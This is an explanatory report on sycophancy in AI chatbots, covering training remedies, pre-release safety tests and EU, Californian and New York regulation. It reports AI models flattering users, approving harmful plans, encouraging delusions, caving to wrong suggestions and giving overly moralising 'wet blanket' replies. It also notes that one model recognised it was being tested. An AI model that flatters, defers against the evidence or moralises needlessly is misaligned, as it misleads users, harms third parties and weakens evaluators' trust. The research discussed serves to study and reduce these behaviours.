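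In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model judge its own answers from other people's points of view. Suppose a researcher asks whether to let an AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model picks three people whom the decision would affect, such as the papers' authors, and writes ten possible replies. For each reply, a fixed copy of the model plays the user and each of the three people, and decides whether that person could accept it. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over those that anyone vetoes.

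The researchers applied this to four fairly small open models.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved of harmful plans | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sided with users whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Sided with both people when each told their version of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Difference from people's approval rate on general advice (points) | 17.8 | 8.0 |

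The third measure is especially useful because it doesn't depend on strangers' verdicts, although sometimes neither person has done anything wrong. In the main tests, one of these models also blamed more people whom the forum had cleared.

Training a model to stay neutral worked less well. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, the neutral model replied that the user's feelings were valid and didn't mention the girlfriend. The model trained with vetoes called the cheating a betrayal of trust. But some models trained with vetoes overplayed the role and claimed to have hurt feelings themselves, so the researchers had to add another round of training.

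Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues warn that the simulated people may reflect stereotypes in the model. The model also has no information about the user's situation beyond what the user has written, so if the user leaves out the newborn, the simulated sister can't mention it.

### Models that stop listening

A model can become less sycophantic by becoming stubborn or unpleasant. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

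*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether less sycophantic models also ignore good information. Models received multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer that differed from their own. The suggestion was right half the time.

| | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
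| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 resisted users' suggestions far better, but it also resisted suggestions from experts, textbooks and search tools. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but models that received them also accepted fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources.

Telling the models that only a private grader would see the reply barely changed how often they followed a user's wrong answer. This suggests they weren't trying to please a particular reader. Training on approval may still have contributed by teaching them a habit of deferring no matter who is reading.

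A sycophancy test should therefore count useful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user objects to every answer. If the model abandons a tenth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses 8 and gains 10, ending with 82. A model that never changed its answers would have a perfect sycophancy score but would stay at 80. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting the rates of both kinds of change and letting models finish their reasoning. When models had too little room to reason, suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction, but with more room it did not.

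Some remedies try to reduce sycophancy while preserving a model's response to evidence. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) takes a similar approach in training, with separate rewards for resisting pressure and responding to evidence. The paper describes this as a controlled case study, limited to models that defer to claims of authority.

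### Tests before release

Release tests can catch a problem whatever its cause. OpenAI had promised that bad behaviour could block a release, and in October 2025 it introduced a test for emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the test as checking for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Later versions of the test simulate long conversations with users who try to draw out bad replies.

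The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 shows how much room for judgement such tests leave. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3 per cent for the previous model to 9.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 1.1 to 3.9 per cent, which OpenAI treated as broadly comparable. OpenAI released the model because tests on real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

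That decision may have been right. OpenAI had built the simulations from especially difficult cases. It used its online tests to look for bad replies, whereas the A/B tests of April 2025 had mainly shown what people liked. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of the total, so online tests can miss a change that matters a lot to a few people. The system card has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may have tested for it without publishing the results.

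OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also describes tests that can block a model, but OpenAI runs these before employees use the model, as part of its precautions against harmful cyber actions.

Anthropic's work on users' wellbeing includes sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. It found that some of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models' replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. That is quick, but it doesn't change the model itself, so people who use the model through another company's app may not get the same protection.

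Even a strict sycophancy test can miss important behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same overall score may fail for different reasons, such as seeking approval or avoiding conflict, and may need different remedies. Sonnet 5 did much better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measures, yet it adopted most users' suggestions in the multiple-choice test. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so its test results may be a poorer guide to how it behaves with users.

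### Who decides that a preference is a bias

Overriding a rating is easiest to justify in the shopping experiment, because many people changed their minds without needing anyone else to tell them they had been wrong. They rated the same conversation again once they knew the result, and this second rating expressed a more considered preference than the momentary one behind the first.

People who asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o are a harder case, since many of them probably knew it was flattering. A company that calls their preference a bias is replacing their judgement with its own. It also has a commercial motive, because it can then dismiss complaints about a cheaper or less friendly model as a craving for flattery. Researchers' standards can also be disputed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used verdicts from Reddit, whose norms many people don't share, and they take no position on which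 reply would be best for a user.

There are good reasons to give people control over a chatbot's tone. A writer may want harsh criticism of a draft, while someone who has just lost a job may want comfort first. ChatGPT's settings for warmth and enthusiasm let both have what they want.

But the biases that affect people's ratings also affect their choice of settings, and those who most enjoy agreement may be the first to ask for more of it. Many others will never open the settings, so they will get the company's default. No default is neutral, and a company that adopts whatever gets the most thumbs-up imposes the majority's momentary preference on everyone.

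Advice also affects people who can't change the chatbot's settings. When a chatbot tells a man that he was right to announce his wife's pregnancy at Christmas, the flattery also harms his brother's wife. Protecting her isn't paternalism, because she never chose the flattery. This argument is strongest for quarrels and harmful plans, and it gives a company little reason to interfere when someone wants praise for a poem.

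A reasonable compromise is to let users choose the chatbot's tone but not whether it corrects false claims or warns of serious harm. Tone and accuracy are hard to separate in practice, since training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. A company that offers a warm setting should therefore test that setting's accuracy separately.

Before people have a draft to defend, companies could also ask them how much criticism they want. But someone who asks for blunt criticism in the morning may resent it by the evening, and it isn't obvious which preference should count.

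### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans concern manipulation. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if a system has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

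The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

A chatbot that learned to flatter from user ratings is a hard case under the first ban. The word "effect" suggests that nobody needs to have planned the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to use the technique. According to recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a company doesn't have to intend the harm. The European Commission goes further in its February 2025 guidelines, saying that a system can manipulate people without its provider intending it, for instance because it learned to in training. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle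 the question.

The tenant would also have to show that the praise impaired their decision, although they might have sent the furious letter anyway. A lost deposit may be too small to count as significant harm. Someone whose delusion a chatbot had encouraged for months would have a stronger claim, and recital 29 allows for harm that accumulates over time.

The second ban doesn't cover most of the biases that training can exploit. Nearly everyone likes agreement and trusts a confident answer, so these tendencies don't come from age, disability or a particular social situation. Gullibility, which chatbots learned to target in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, doesn't come from them either. The ban would cover a child and might cover someone with a long-term mental illness. Exploiting the same bias could therefore be illegal with one user but not with another.

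### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. A general assistant that remembers its users could fall within this definition.

If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default tell them at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

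None of this restricts training on ratings or return visits. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

A label can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but it does little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot had been instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as an AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships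 and wellbeing.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people less trusting of the chatbot and less inclined to return to it, but didn't reliably change how right they felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

Either of the stronger warnings could still have a small benefit. The results for both were compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in how strongly people felt they were in the right, and the researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of 0.15 or more would matter. Companies have little reason to adopt such warnings voluntarily, because the warnings reduce trust and make people less inclined to return.

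Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York State Senate bill from the 2025–2026 session, S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. The bill would change the product instead of relying on users to resist it, but it is meant to protect minors, and the adults in these experiments were also swayed.
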